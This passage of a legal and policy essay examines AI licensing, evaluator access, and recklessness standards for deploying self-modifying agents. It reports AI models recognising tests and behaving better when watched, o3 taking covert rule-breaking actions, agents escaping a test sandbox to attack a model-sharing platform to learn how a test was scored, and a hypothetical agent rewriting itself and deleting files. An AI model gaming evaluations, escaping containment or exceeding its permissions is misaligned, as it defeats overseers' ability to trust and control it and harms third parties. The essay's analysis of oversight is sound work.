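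METR had much better access when it examined the same subject again in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A regulator would need a legal right to the private version, with penalties for supplying false information.

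Today's evidence could be enough to authorise System C, if the developer made a narrow claim about a well-isolated computer. It would not be enough for System E, which does most of the research on its successor, if the regulator wanted confidence that E was aligned. E's developer could argue that E can't yet do much damage, but the successor it is used to build might be able to.

### Models that recognise tests

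A test is useful only if the system behaves the same way in it as in real use. Suppose C goes through 1,000 tests without leaking a file. Normally the regulator could be 95% confident that C leaks files in fewer than about 0.3% of such tasks. If C recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to about 3%. If C recognised all of them, the regulator learns nothing about what C does when it thinks the work is real. The developer may not know how many C recognised.

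Models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use in 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use and asked how likely each item was to be a test. Given one randomly chosen item of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

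AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

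Researchers can sometimes suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in real use. By altering the model's internal activity, they got it to write in its real-use style even when it was given a clue that it was being tested. They knew what to look for because they had planted the difference themselves, but a regulator would not know.

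The problem has already affected judgements about commercial models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and this problem was the main point on which METR disagreed with the company. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

C would also be harder to test because it keeps what it learns. If one version saves a note about what the regulator's tests look like, every later version starts with that note. The regulator could use disguised copies of C's real jobs as tests, and search C's memory for signs that it had recognised them as tests.

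### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An official who reads only the application sees only what the developer chose to include. The resident auditors in Khanna's bill could see failed tests as well as successful ones and watch how the staff handled an alarm.

California's AB 1 would embed evaluators in AI laboratories. They would not decide whether a developer could deploy a model, but if the state later wanted to require licences, it would already have people inside the laboratories who knew the systems.

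Laboratories have meanwhile begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents that the companies used internally. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

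Amodei likened this arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, saying that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

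The point about authority matters most for a licensing law. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors when they find something embarrassing, but METR's staff still need Anthropic's permission for access. METR's reviews have been useful and often critical, which is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced it. A statute could make the access permanent, have the agency choose and pay the auditors, and bar them from working for the laboratory for some years afterwards.

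Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then check the investigators' reasoning, and rival companies could copy whatever worked. A regulator could adopt this by publishing the evidence behind each decision, except trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

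### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States has already had something close to a licensing system for a few weeks, without a statute. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, treats the result as licensing in practice.

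The government took two models away from existing customers and allowed them back 19 days later. It could act this quickly partly because it was using a power it already had. A new agency that had to consult, test and give reasons would be slower, so a licensing law should include an emergency power to suspend a system before the full review.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it publicly. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer can't prepare evidence for a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether two companies got the same treatment. Some secrecy makes sense, since developers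 could train their models to pass a published test, but a regulator can keep the test questions secret and still publish what they cover.

A company in Anthropic's position would also have trouble challenging the decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most actions taken under it from the usual federal rules on public consultation and judicial review. The company could still bring constitutional claims, but a judge would not normally reconsider whether the model was dangerous. A licensing law could require written reasons and give the developer a quick appeal to a tribunal allowed to see secret evidence, with the system kept off during the appeal.

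Export controls are also a poor tool for E. They are meant to stop technology from reaching foreigners, and E might never leave the laboratory that built it.

### Do regulators know enough?

Opponents of licensing often object that officials will not understand the systems they are supposed to judge. Laboratories pay far more than governments and see the evidence first. A regulator without enough expertise may approve whatever looks professional or refuse anything unfamiliar.

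Legislators could let the government get its expertise from licensed private auditors, like those in Obernolte's FRONTIER Act. Officials would still need to know enough to judge the auditors, but that is easier than judging every model. Under a similar draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June, officials could order an extra audit at any time, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the attorney general, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ControlAI's plan instead has a scientific advisory group working alongside the regulator's board.

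Delegation can go wrong, however. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found serious weaknesses in that oversight. An auditor whom the developer hires and can replace would have a similar conflict of interest.

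Cotra's argument makes the objection harder to answer. If nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control, a regulator can't recruit someone who does, however much it pays. But the developers don't know either, so this isn't a reason to let them decide alone. METR's reviews also suggest that a small team can find important weaknesses in a safety argument even if it couldn't build the model or write a better argument. A regulator that can do this is competent to refuse a bad application, though it may still struggle to recognise a good one.

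### Does licensing protect the largest companies?

If an application cost $10 million to prepare, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Large developers might therefore welcome a licence requirement that keeps competitors out.

Mowshowitz answers this objection for AB 1 and SB 27 by pointing out that their main restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. That answer is good for those bills but weaker for a rule covering every self-modifying system, because a student or a company with five employees could build C. Exempting small developers would protect competition, but it would also let them run C on the open internet without permission.

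A better solution may be to match the amount of paperwork to what the system can access. Someone running C on an isolated computer could file a short form. A start-up using a set of controls the regulator had already approved could rely on the existing safety case and would only have to show that it had installed the controls correctly. Any system with money, passwords or access to other people's computers would need the full application, whoever owned the system.

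Large companies can also influence the rules. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and the draft leaked in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that it would override parts of state law and set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's systems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record.

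### Who should have to prove what

Calvin's complaint is about the burden of proof, which a licence would put on the developer. If the evidence were strong either way, it would rarely matter who had the burden. But the evidence about E is now so weak that the government couldn't prove E dangerous and the laboratory couldn't prove E safe, so whoever had the burden would lose.

There are good reasons for the developer to bear the burden of proof. The developer designed the system, holds most of the evidence and can collect more, and will keep the profits if the system works. Other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The drawback is that some safe and useful systems would not be deployed.

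The law would also have to specify how much proof is enough. Anthropic's July models might have passed if the developer only had to show that catastrophe was unlikely, since METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but they would have failed if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence. The standard should also vary between systems, because a 1% chance that C deletes its own test files on an isolated computer is tolerable, but a 1% chance that E's successor escapes human control is not.

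At the stricter standard, a regulator today would probably have to refuse every application for a system like E, so the licensing scheme would amount to a moratorium. Supporters of Khanna's bill might be content with that, as the ban in his summary is supposed to last until safeguards exist. But a legislature that wants a moratorium should vote for one openly. Otherwise developers will spend millions on applications that can't succeed, and may ask a court whether an agency with a duty to consider licences can refuse them all.

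The law should also state what evidence would end the refusals. It could require, for instance, that monitors catch a set share of the misconduct that outside testers plant, and that a model behave equally well in tests it can't distinguish from real work. Until someone met those conditions, the regulator could still license C for narrow jobs on isolated computers.

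## Recklessness, and recklessness about what

A developer that deploys a self-modifying system without a licence may be defying the law, may have misjudged its own system, or may never have thought about the matter. Criminal law usually treats these cases differently, according to what the defendant intended, knew or should have known, which is called the fault element of a crime. The name "reckless unauthorised deployment" identifies the fault element as recklessness but does not specify which risk the developer must have ignored.

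### Levels of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly copied, has four levels of fault. Strict liability requires none of them. Suppose an agent crashes a hospital's computers:

- Intention: the developer released the agent in order to crash them. (The Code calls this "purpose".)
- Knowledge: the developer only wanted to sell the agent, but knew it was almost certain to crash them.
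- Recklessness: the developer realised there was a serious and unjustified risk of a crash, and released the agent anyway.
- Negligence: the developer didn't realise this, but a reasonable developer would have.
- Strict liability: the developer is liable even if a reasonable developer would have done the same.

Under the Code, recklessness and negligence involve the same risk and differ only in whether the defendant was aware of it, as Giannini and Kwik (2023) explain in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, a study of criminal liability for AI and self-driving cars. Most continental European systems have no separate level for recklessness and divide it between intent and negligence. A developer who foresees that the agent may crash the hospital and accepts this has a form of intent called *dolus eventualis*. One who foresees it but unreasonably trusts that it won't happen is only negligent.

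### The American and English tests

Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding it must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the developer knew about the risk, that the risk was substantial, and that the developer didn't have a good enough reason to take it.

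English law used to define recklessness more broadly. In *R v Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords held that someone who created an obvious risk of damaging property could be reckless without having thought about the risk. The Lords abandoned this test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and did about £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed their convictions and held that a defendant must be aware of a risk, and that taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knows about.

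The English test doesn't require a substantial risk. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *R v Brady* (2006), in which a drunk man fell from a nightclub balcony and badly injured a woman dancing below. A small risk can be enough if there is no good reason to take it.

Both tests can put a laboratory at a legal disadvantage for studying its model's risks. If it records a 1% chance of escape, prosecutors have strong evidence that it knew of the danger, while a laboratory that never investigated can say it didn't know. A licensing law can reduce this problem by requiring every applicant to assess the risk, but that doesn't help with developers who never apply.

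### Four risks a developer could disregard

"Reckless unauthorised deployment" could refer to any of four risks:

1. The system belongs to the class that needs approval.
2. The system doesn't have approval.
3. The system will get into use.
4. The system will do harm.

Suppose a start-up sells a coding agent to 200 companies. The law requires approval for any agent that can change its own code. The start-up's engineers made the folder containing that code read-only, so they believe the agent can't change it, and the company has never applied for approval. But the agent can run commands as an administrator, which lets it remove the restriction. It later rewrites itself and deletes a customer's files.

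On the first risk, the start-up isn't reckless under either test if its belief was honest. The answer would change if an engineer had asked before the launch whether the agent could make itself an administrator, and the chief executive had told her to ship it anyway. It would probably also change if the start-up had known exactly what the agent could edit but thought the legal term "code" didn't cover it, because a mistake about the law is usually no excuse.

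Courts have disagreed about this kind of mistake when a statute doesn't mention fault. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man owned a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun he had to register. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. In the English case *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men had a stun gun that they believed was a torch, and the Court of Appeal held that their belief was no defence. Like all three men, the start-up had something with a regulated ability that it didn't know about.

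The result is the opposite if the fault element concerns only the second risk, that of lacking approval. The start-up knows it has no approval, because it never applied, so it is guilty despite its honest mistake about the agent. So is almost every other developer who misjudges a system, which makes this version close to strict liability. It would mainly protect companies that were mistaken about their paperwork, such as one that hadn't noticed its licence had expired. American law doesn't always excuse even that kind of mistake. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove that a man knew his hand grenades were unregistered.

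The third risk is trivial here because the start-up released the agent on purpose. It matters for systems that are supposed to stay inside a company, such as a prototype that an employee connects to a live customer account or a test agent that gets onto the internet.

The fourth risk depends on how specific the developer's foresight must be. The engineers knew that coding agents sometimes delete files, but they didn't foresee that this one would rewrite itself first. Giannini and Kwik raise the same problem for negligence, where a court has to decide whether the defendant should have foreseen the particular accident or only some risk of harm. They quote a maxim from the safety literature: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." If general foresight were enough, everyone who deployed an AI system would have foreseen harm, and the case would depend only on whether the risk was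 justified. But hardly anyone could be reckless about a system that invents its own methods if the law required foresight of the exact chain of events.

A workable rule between these could require prosecutors to prove that the developer foresaw the type of harm and roughly how it could happen, for instance that an agent with administrator rights might destroy customers' data. Under that rule, the start-up might be reckless if its engineers knew the agent had administrator rights. Its mistake about the folder would be no defence, because the agent could have deleted the files without changing its own code.

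If a statute says only that nobody may "recklessly deploy an unauthorised self-modifying system", a court has to work out which of these risks the defendant must have been reckless about. When a statute names one level of fault without saying which parts of the crime it applies to, the Model Penal Code applies it to all of them unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. Under that rule, prosecutors would have to prove recklessness about the first three risks, but not the fourth, because harm isn't part of the crime. The start-up would go free because of the first.

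### What the proposals require

Besides the British draft and Khanna's bill, several other proposals would create relevant crimes. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), calls it the AI Agent Accountability Act and describes separate tests for operators and developers. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026).

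Focal News reported that one of the bills California legislators introduced in December would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. White lists a bill on developer liability, possibly the same one, among those Attorney General Bonta supports. Italy has gone furthest, because its Law 132/2025 is already in force and requires the government to create new crimes by decree.

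| Proposal | Conduct | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| British draft, section 7 | Developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intention, or "reckless disregard" |
| British draft, section 9 | Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intention |
| British draft, section 13 | Failing to take prescribed precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence |
| British draft, section 14 | Automated AI research | Intention |
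| Khanna's summary | Deploying an unauthorised system | Knowledge |
| Khanna's summary | Disabling safeguards, kill switches, logs or containment | Unclear |
| Hawley-Murphy bill, operators | Damage or loss from an agent's hacking | Recklessness, though reports differ |
| Hawley-Murphy bill, developers | Lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knew or should have known the agent could hack |
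| California bill | Letting a model escape human control | Unclear |
| Florida proposal | Making AI that people use to commit crimes | Unclear |
| Italy, planned crimes | Omitting safety measures and so causing real danger | Intent or negligence |

### Recklessness in the British draft

Section 8 of ControlAI's draft defines "reckless disregard" more broadly than *R v G* defines recklessness. There must have been a substantial risk that a person's activities could develop superintelligence, or help to. The person must have either gone ahead despite that risk or "failed to give due consideration" to it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. A developer who never thought about the risk can therefore be guilty, as under *Caldwell*. The word "due" may also cover someone who thought about the risk too briefly and wrongly dismissed it.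 That is close to negligence, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The draft also makes the risk easier to prove by presuming a substantial risk if the activities resulted in a material improvement in one of the listed dangerous skills, or were "materially connected with" one. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to write better software and later finds that the model has also become much better at breaking into computers. The prosecution wouldn't have to show that this brought superintelligence closer. The jury would consider only whether a reasonable laboratory would have given the risk more thought or stopped.

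A second presumption covers the laboratory's conduct. If the laboratory failed to take a precaution that regulations required, and the failure was materially connected with the risk, that would be enough to prove reckless disregard "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The first presumption lacks those words, so a court might have to treat it as conclusive. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Salabiaku v France* (1988) that criminal laws may use presumptions within reasonable limits. A conclusive presumption that could help send someone to prison for life would be hard to defend.

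Deployment is the later and more dangerous stage, but its offence has the narrower test. Suppose a British company obtains a foreign model, suspects that it may be superintelligent, and runs it anyway. Section 9 requires intention, and an English court would probably require proof that the company knew what it was deploying, so suspicion might not be enough. A developer who took the same risk while training a model in Britain could go to prison for life. ControlAI presumably relies on section 7 to stop such systems before anyone can deploy them, but the draft excludes work carried out wholly abroad. Adding recklessness to section 9 would cover such cases.

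### Knowingly deploying an unauthorised system

Khanna's summary, as Stan reports it, describes punishing people who "knowingly deploy an unauthorised system". Knowledge is a higher standard than recklessness, and the start-up would probably escape punishment because it didn't know its agent could rewrite itself.

The phrase doesn't settle whether a developer must also know that the system is unauthorised. *Freed* suggests that the developer need not know, at least for things as obviously dangerous as grenades. *Liparota v. United States* (1985) suggests the opposite. There, the Supreme Court interpreted a law against knowingly acquiring food stamps in an unauthorised way, and required proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unauthorised. A court would probably be more inclined to follow *Freed* for an experimental frontier model and *Liparota* for a personal assistant that keeps notes.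 Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying what the developer must know.

Knowledge is also easier to prove than it sounds, because American courts can treat people who choose not to find out as if they knew. Under the usual test for wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court described in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. If the start-up's engineers had strongly suspected that the agent could edit its code, and had cancelled a test to avoid finding out, a jury could treat them as having known. If they had only suspected it, they would be reckless, and Khanna's offence wouldn't cover them.

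OpenAI ran its July tests without its product safeguards. If that counts as disabling safeguards, the summary's second offence, an employee who set up an ordinary hacking evaluation could commit a crime, however well sealed the environment was. The bill would need an exception for authorised tests, or a requirement that the employee knew people would be in danger.

Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that "destroys civilian populations". Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, crimes against humanity involve a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the defendant must know about the attack. A developer who took a risk that ended in such destruction wouldn't fit that definition, so the bill would need either its own fault element or a different name for the crime.

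### Hacking without a hacker

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as holding companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. In 葉's account, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage by hacking. These are different crimes, because recklessness in Roll Call's version is the state of mind of a person, who might only have suspected that the agent would hack something. 葉's version requires the person to know what the agent will do, and applies "recklessly" to software, which has no state of mind that a court currently recognises.

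The bill holds developers to something like a negligence standard. Leading laboratories test their models' hacking ability and often publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. A case against one of them would mostly depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The senators are trying to fix a real weakness in computer-crime law, which was written when a break-in required a person who intended it. The best-known early case concerned a program that got out of control. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show that the internet's security was poor, and he designed the worm to avoid doing damage. It checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that defenders would make their computers falsely report that they did, so he programmed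 the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would check the same computer. Copies piled up, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding.

Morris argued that he hadn't intended any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the law then required intent only for the unauthorised access and no fault for the damage that followed. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

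Congress has since written different levels of fault into the same statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If the harm is serious enough, a first offender can face up to ten years in prison for intentionally damaging a computer, up to five for breaking in and recklessly causing damage, and up to one for breaking in and causing damage without any fault as to the damage. The last two crimes still require intentional, unauthorised access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know the act is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is ten years, or life under a later section if the act causes or risks serious damage to human welfare or national security.

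Morris met the first condition because he meant his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas a developer whose agent breaks out of a test has no such intention. According to Roll Call, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He accepted that criminal law has a place but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

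Agents can also go beyond a lawful request after release. In one scenario in Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a user gives an agent a legal objective, and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. The user didn't intend the crime, the developer may not have been able to predict it, and the agent isn't a legal person. Recklessness can still make the user or developer liable, but only if they were aware that the agent might do something of the kind.

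### Omitting safety measures: Italy

Italy's planned crimes depend on danger, not on whether the system was approved. Article 24 of Law 132/2025 requires the government to punish people who fail to adopt or update safety measures when they produce AI systems, put them on the market or use them professionally. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The crimes would cover both intent and negligence, and so would include developers who accepted the danger, those who foresaw it but hoped it would not happen, and those who never thought about it. The government must also take account of how much control the defendant actually had over the system.

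The start-up would probably be safe, because deleting a customer's files doesn't normally endanger anyone's life. It might not be if the customer were a hospital. Parliament gave the government 12 months from October 2025 to write these rules, and it is unclear whether a final decree has followed. The parts already in force include a crime of spreading harmful deepfakes and longer sentences for some crimes committed with AI.

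### Was OpenAI reckless?

If a permission rule had covered OpenAI's tests in July 2026 and the company had run them without applying, it would have known that it had no approval. It would be harder to decide whether the company had been reckless about the risks of escape and harm.

OpenAI believed its test environment was highly isolated, but it had already had two warnings. Agents had been on the internet in May, and an internal service had failed days before the run. Since this was a hacking test, anyone who foresaw an escape could easily have foreseen a break-in.

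Under *R v G*, the prosecution would have to prove that someone was aware of the risk of escape and unreasonably took it. The staff who dealt with the failure didn't know about the agents' message board, and public accounts don't show that whoever approved the run knew about the sightings in May, so a conviction looks doubtful. (Whether a court may combine what different employees knew is a question of corporate liability.) The case would be much stronger under a test like section 8's, with escape in place of superintelligence, because failing to consider the risk would be enough. The draft also directs courts to consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk".

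Existing hacking laws fit even less well. The American crime of recklessly causing damage first requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. The British crime probably wouldn't apply either, because nobody knew that the agents were making unauthorised changes to someone else's servers.

Recklessness would be easier to prove in the next such case, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents and Congress has held hearings on them. A developer that now runs a hacking test with a possible route to the internet will struggle to persuade a jury that it never considered an escape. As news of these incidents makes developers more aware of the risk, conduct that was once careless can become reckless.

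### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. According to White, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to secure and monitor its models adequately during testing, and according to Focal News, of failing to disclose the attack and related incidents in time. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack, so the state probably has to rely mostly on more general law.

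Foreseeability helps to establish negligence. It concerns what a reasonable company would have expected, so California doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI actually expected the harm. The state also has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor would, because the lawsuit is civil. OpenAI could therefore lose without having been reckless.

Much will depend on how the court describes the event. It was easy to foresee that an agent with hacking skills and no safeguards might break into something if it got out, but much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would together attack a model-sharing platform to learn how a test was scored. The broader description seems fairer, since a sealed environment is supposed to contain agents whatever their reasons for leaving. But California still has to show that OpenAI should have expected the seal to fail, and the sightings in May are probably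 its best evidence. The lawsuit may also produce internal documents showing who knew about the sightings. Those documents would matter far more in a future criminal case than the judgment itself.

### A 1% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a laboratory deploys a model that some experts think has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, while others put the chance at one in a million. The laboratory knows both estimates. Nothing goes wrong, but prosecutors charge the laboratory's chief executive with recklessly endangering the public.

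The Model Penal Code sets no minimum probability for a "substantial" risk, so even a 1% risk could qualify. In *People v. Hall* (2000), after a skier going too fast hit and killed another man, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial even if the harm is unlikely, especially when the harm would be very serious. For example, pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone and pulling the trigger clearly creates a substantial risk, although the victim has a five in six chance of surviving.

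Safety regulators already use much smaller numbers. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is greater than one in 5,000 a year. A 1% yearly chance is 50 times that limit.

The disagreement between experts matters less than it might seem. If the jurors thought each group equally likely to be right, the overall risk would be about 0.5%. If they gave the pessimists only a one in ten chance, it would still be about 0.1%, five times the British limit. The defence would argue that the optimists might be right and that this creates a reasonable doubt. But while the jury must be sure of the facts, such as what the chief executive knew, it doesn't have to be sure that a catastrophe would have happened. Someone who fires into a shed without knowing whether anyone is inside can be reckless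 even if the shed is empty.

The defence has better arguments, the first of which is that the risk estimate may have little evidence behind it. A one in five risk from a known disease is based on data from thousands of patients, while a 1% risk from a new kind of AI may be little more than an expert's intuition. If any alarming figure were enough, one pessimist could make every deployment count as reckless, because even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A court should therefore ask what evidence supports an estimate before multiplying it by the number of people who could die.

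The second is sincerity. A chief executive who read both groups' work and honestly sided with the optimists wasn't conscious of a substantial risk. The jury could disbelieve him, particularly if he had bought insurance against the catastrophe or told colleagues he was worried. If it believed him, he would be at most negligent.

The third is justification. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 20% risk of death if the patient would otherwise die and agrees to it. A laboratory might point to new medicines, or argue that a less careful competitor would soon have released something similar. The British draft rules out intended benefits as a defence only for intentional development, so a jury might consider them in a case of reckless development. The comparison with surgery is weak because the people at risk from the model never agreed to the risk, and most of the profit goes to the laboratory.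 The argument about competitors is even weaker, because anyone in a race could use it.

A jury is badly placed to decide how much risk a country should accept. If the catastrophe has happened, hindsight will make it look likely, and if it hasn't, the warnings may look hysterical. A legislature or regulator could set the limit in advance. A licence might require the developer to stop if its own tests or the regulator's show more than a given chance of escape. The jury would then decide whether the chief executive knew that the system had crossed that limit, which is an ordinary question about evidence.

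### Small fines for everyone, prison for the reckless

Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by creating two crimes. The first, deploying a system in the regulated class without approval, would carry strict liability and a modest fine. The second, recklessly endangering people by deploying or testing an AI system, could lead to prison. It should apply with or without a licence, because licensed developers can also ignore warnings.

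The start-up would pay the fine for its unlicensed agent. It would face the second charge only if its staff knew about a serious risk to people, which seems unlikely for an agent that edits ordinary business software. A laboratory that ran a dangerous test after watching its agents escape could face both charges.

This arrangement has precedents in the Model Penal Code, which generally allows strict liability only for minor violations that can't lead to prison, and has a separate crime of recklessly endangering another person. Strict liability for the first crime also lets a regulator act without proving what the developer's staff were thinking, which only the developer knows. The regulator can instead check whether the system can edit its own code and whether the developer has a licence.

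Krook instead proposes that people who use agents be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and guilty of a crime of intent if they knowingly bypass an AI's guardrails. Developers would have duties of corporate governance and be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, so they would answer for damage without proof of fault. This is easier to defend when the penalty is money than when it is prison, because prison without fault would punish even a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

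Fining a start-up for an honest and careful mistake can seem unfair, even if the fine is small. In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), Canada's Supreme Court held that people charged with most regulatory offences can avoid conviction by proving that they took reasonable care. Under that rule, the start-up would have to show that it had properly tested what its agent could edit. This would give developers a good reason to run those tests and remove the advantage of not knowing what their agents can edit.

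A more serious objection is that a modest fine may not deter anyone. If an application costs $10 million and the regulator detects one unlicensed deployment in four, a company that cares only about money will apply only if the fine is more than $40 million. Waiting for approval costs money too, so the fine would have to be higher still. A fine that small companies can survive may therefore be cheaper for large ones than getting a licence. Fines based on turnover would help, as would a separate fine for every day of unlicensed use. The regulator would also need the power to order the system shut down.

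The more serious crime could be too hard to prove. Britain had an offence of reckless driving until the Road Traffic Act 1991 replaced it with dangerous driving, which depends on how far the driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Parliament made the change partly because juries struggled to decide what drivers had been thinking. The same change for AI would cover a laboratory that never considered the danger. But there is not yet a standard for testing an agent that rewrites itself that is as widely understood as competent driving. Until there is, awareness of the danger is a safer basis for sending someone to prison.

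The two crimes also don't cover a developer that knows it needs a licence but deploys without one because it is confident that the system is safe. That developer isn't reckless about harm, and the fine may be too small to deter it. A licensing system can't survive if large companies can ignore the regulator and pay a fine, so there should be a third crime, between the other two, of knowingly deploying a system that needs approval and doesn't have it. Khanna's offence could be this crime if the bill made clear that the developer must know both that the system needs approval and that it has none. A written notice from the regulator would prove that the developer knew it needed approval, and the company's own files would usually prove that it knew it had none.

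## Who could be prosecuted, and whether breaches would be found

Prosecutors would have to charge a company or a person with unlicensed deployment, since the AI system isn't a legal person and has no money or freedom to lose. Krook points out that punishing one copy of the system would also achieve little, because the user could start another.

Suppose a laboratory runs System E, the model that does most of the research on its successor, without a licence. The head of research approved the run and an engineer started it. The chief executive had told staff to get every licence they needed, but never checked whether they had.

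### The company

If the crime is one of strict liability, the company is easy to convict, because it ran the system without a licence. For a crime that requires knowledge or recklessness, a court also needs a rule about whose state of mind counts as the company's.

American courts use a broad rule called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). It treats employees' acts and thoughts as the company's own if the employees were doing their jobs and meant at least partly to benefit the company (Diamantis, *Algorithms Acting Badly*, 2021). An employee can meet this test while disobeying orders, so if an engineer knowingly ran a system without a licence, the company could be guilty even if the chief executive had forbidden it.

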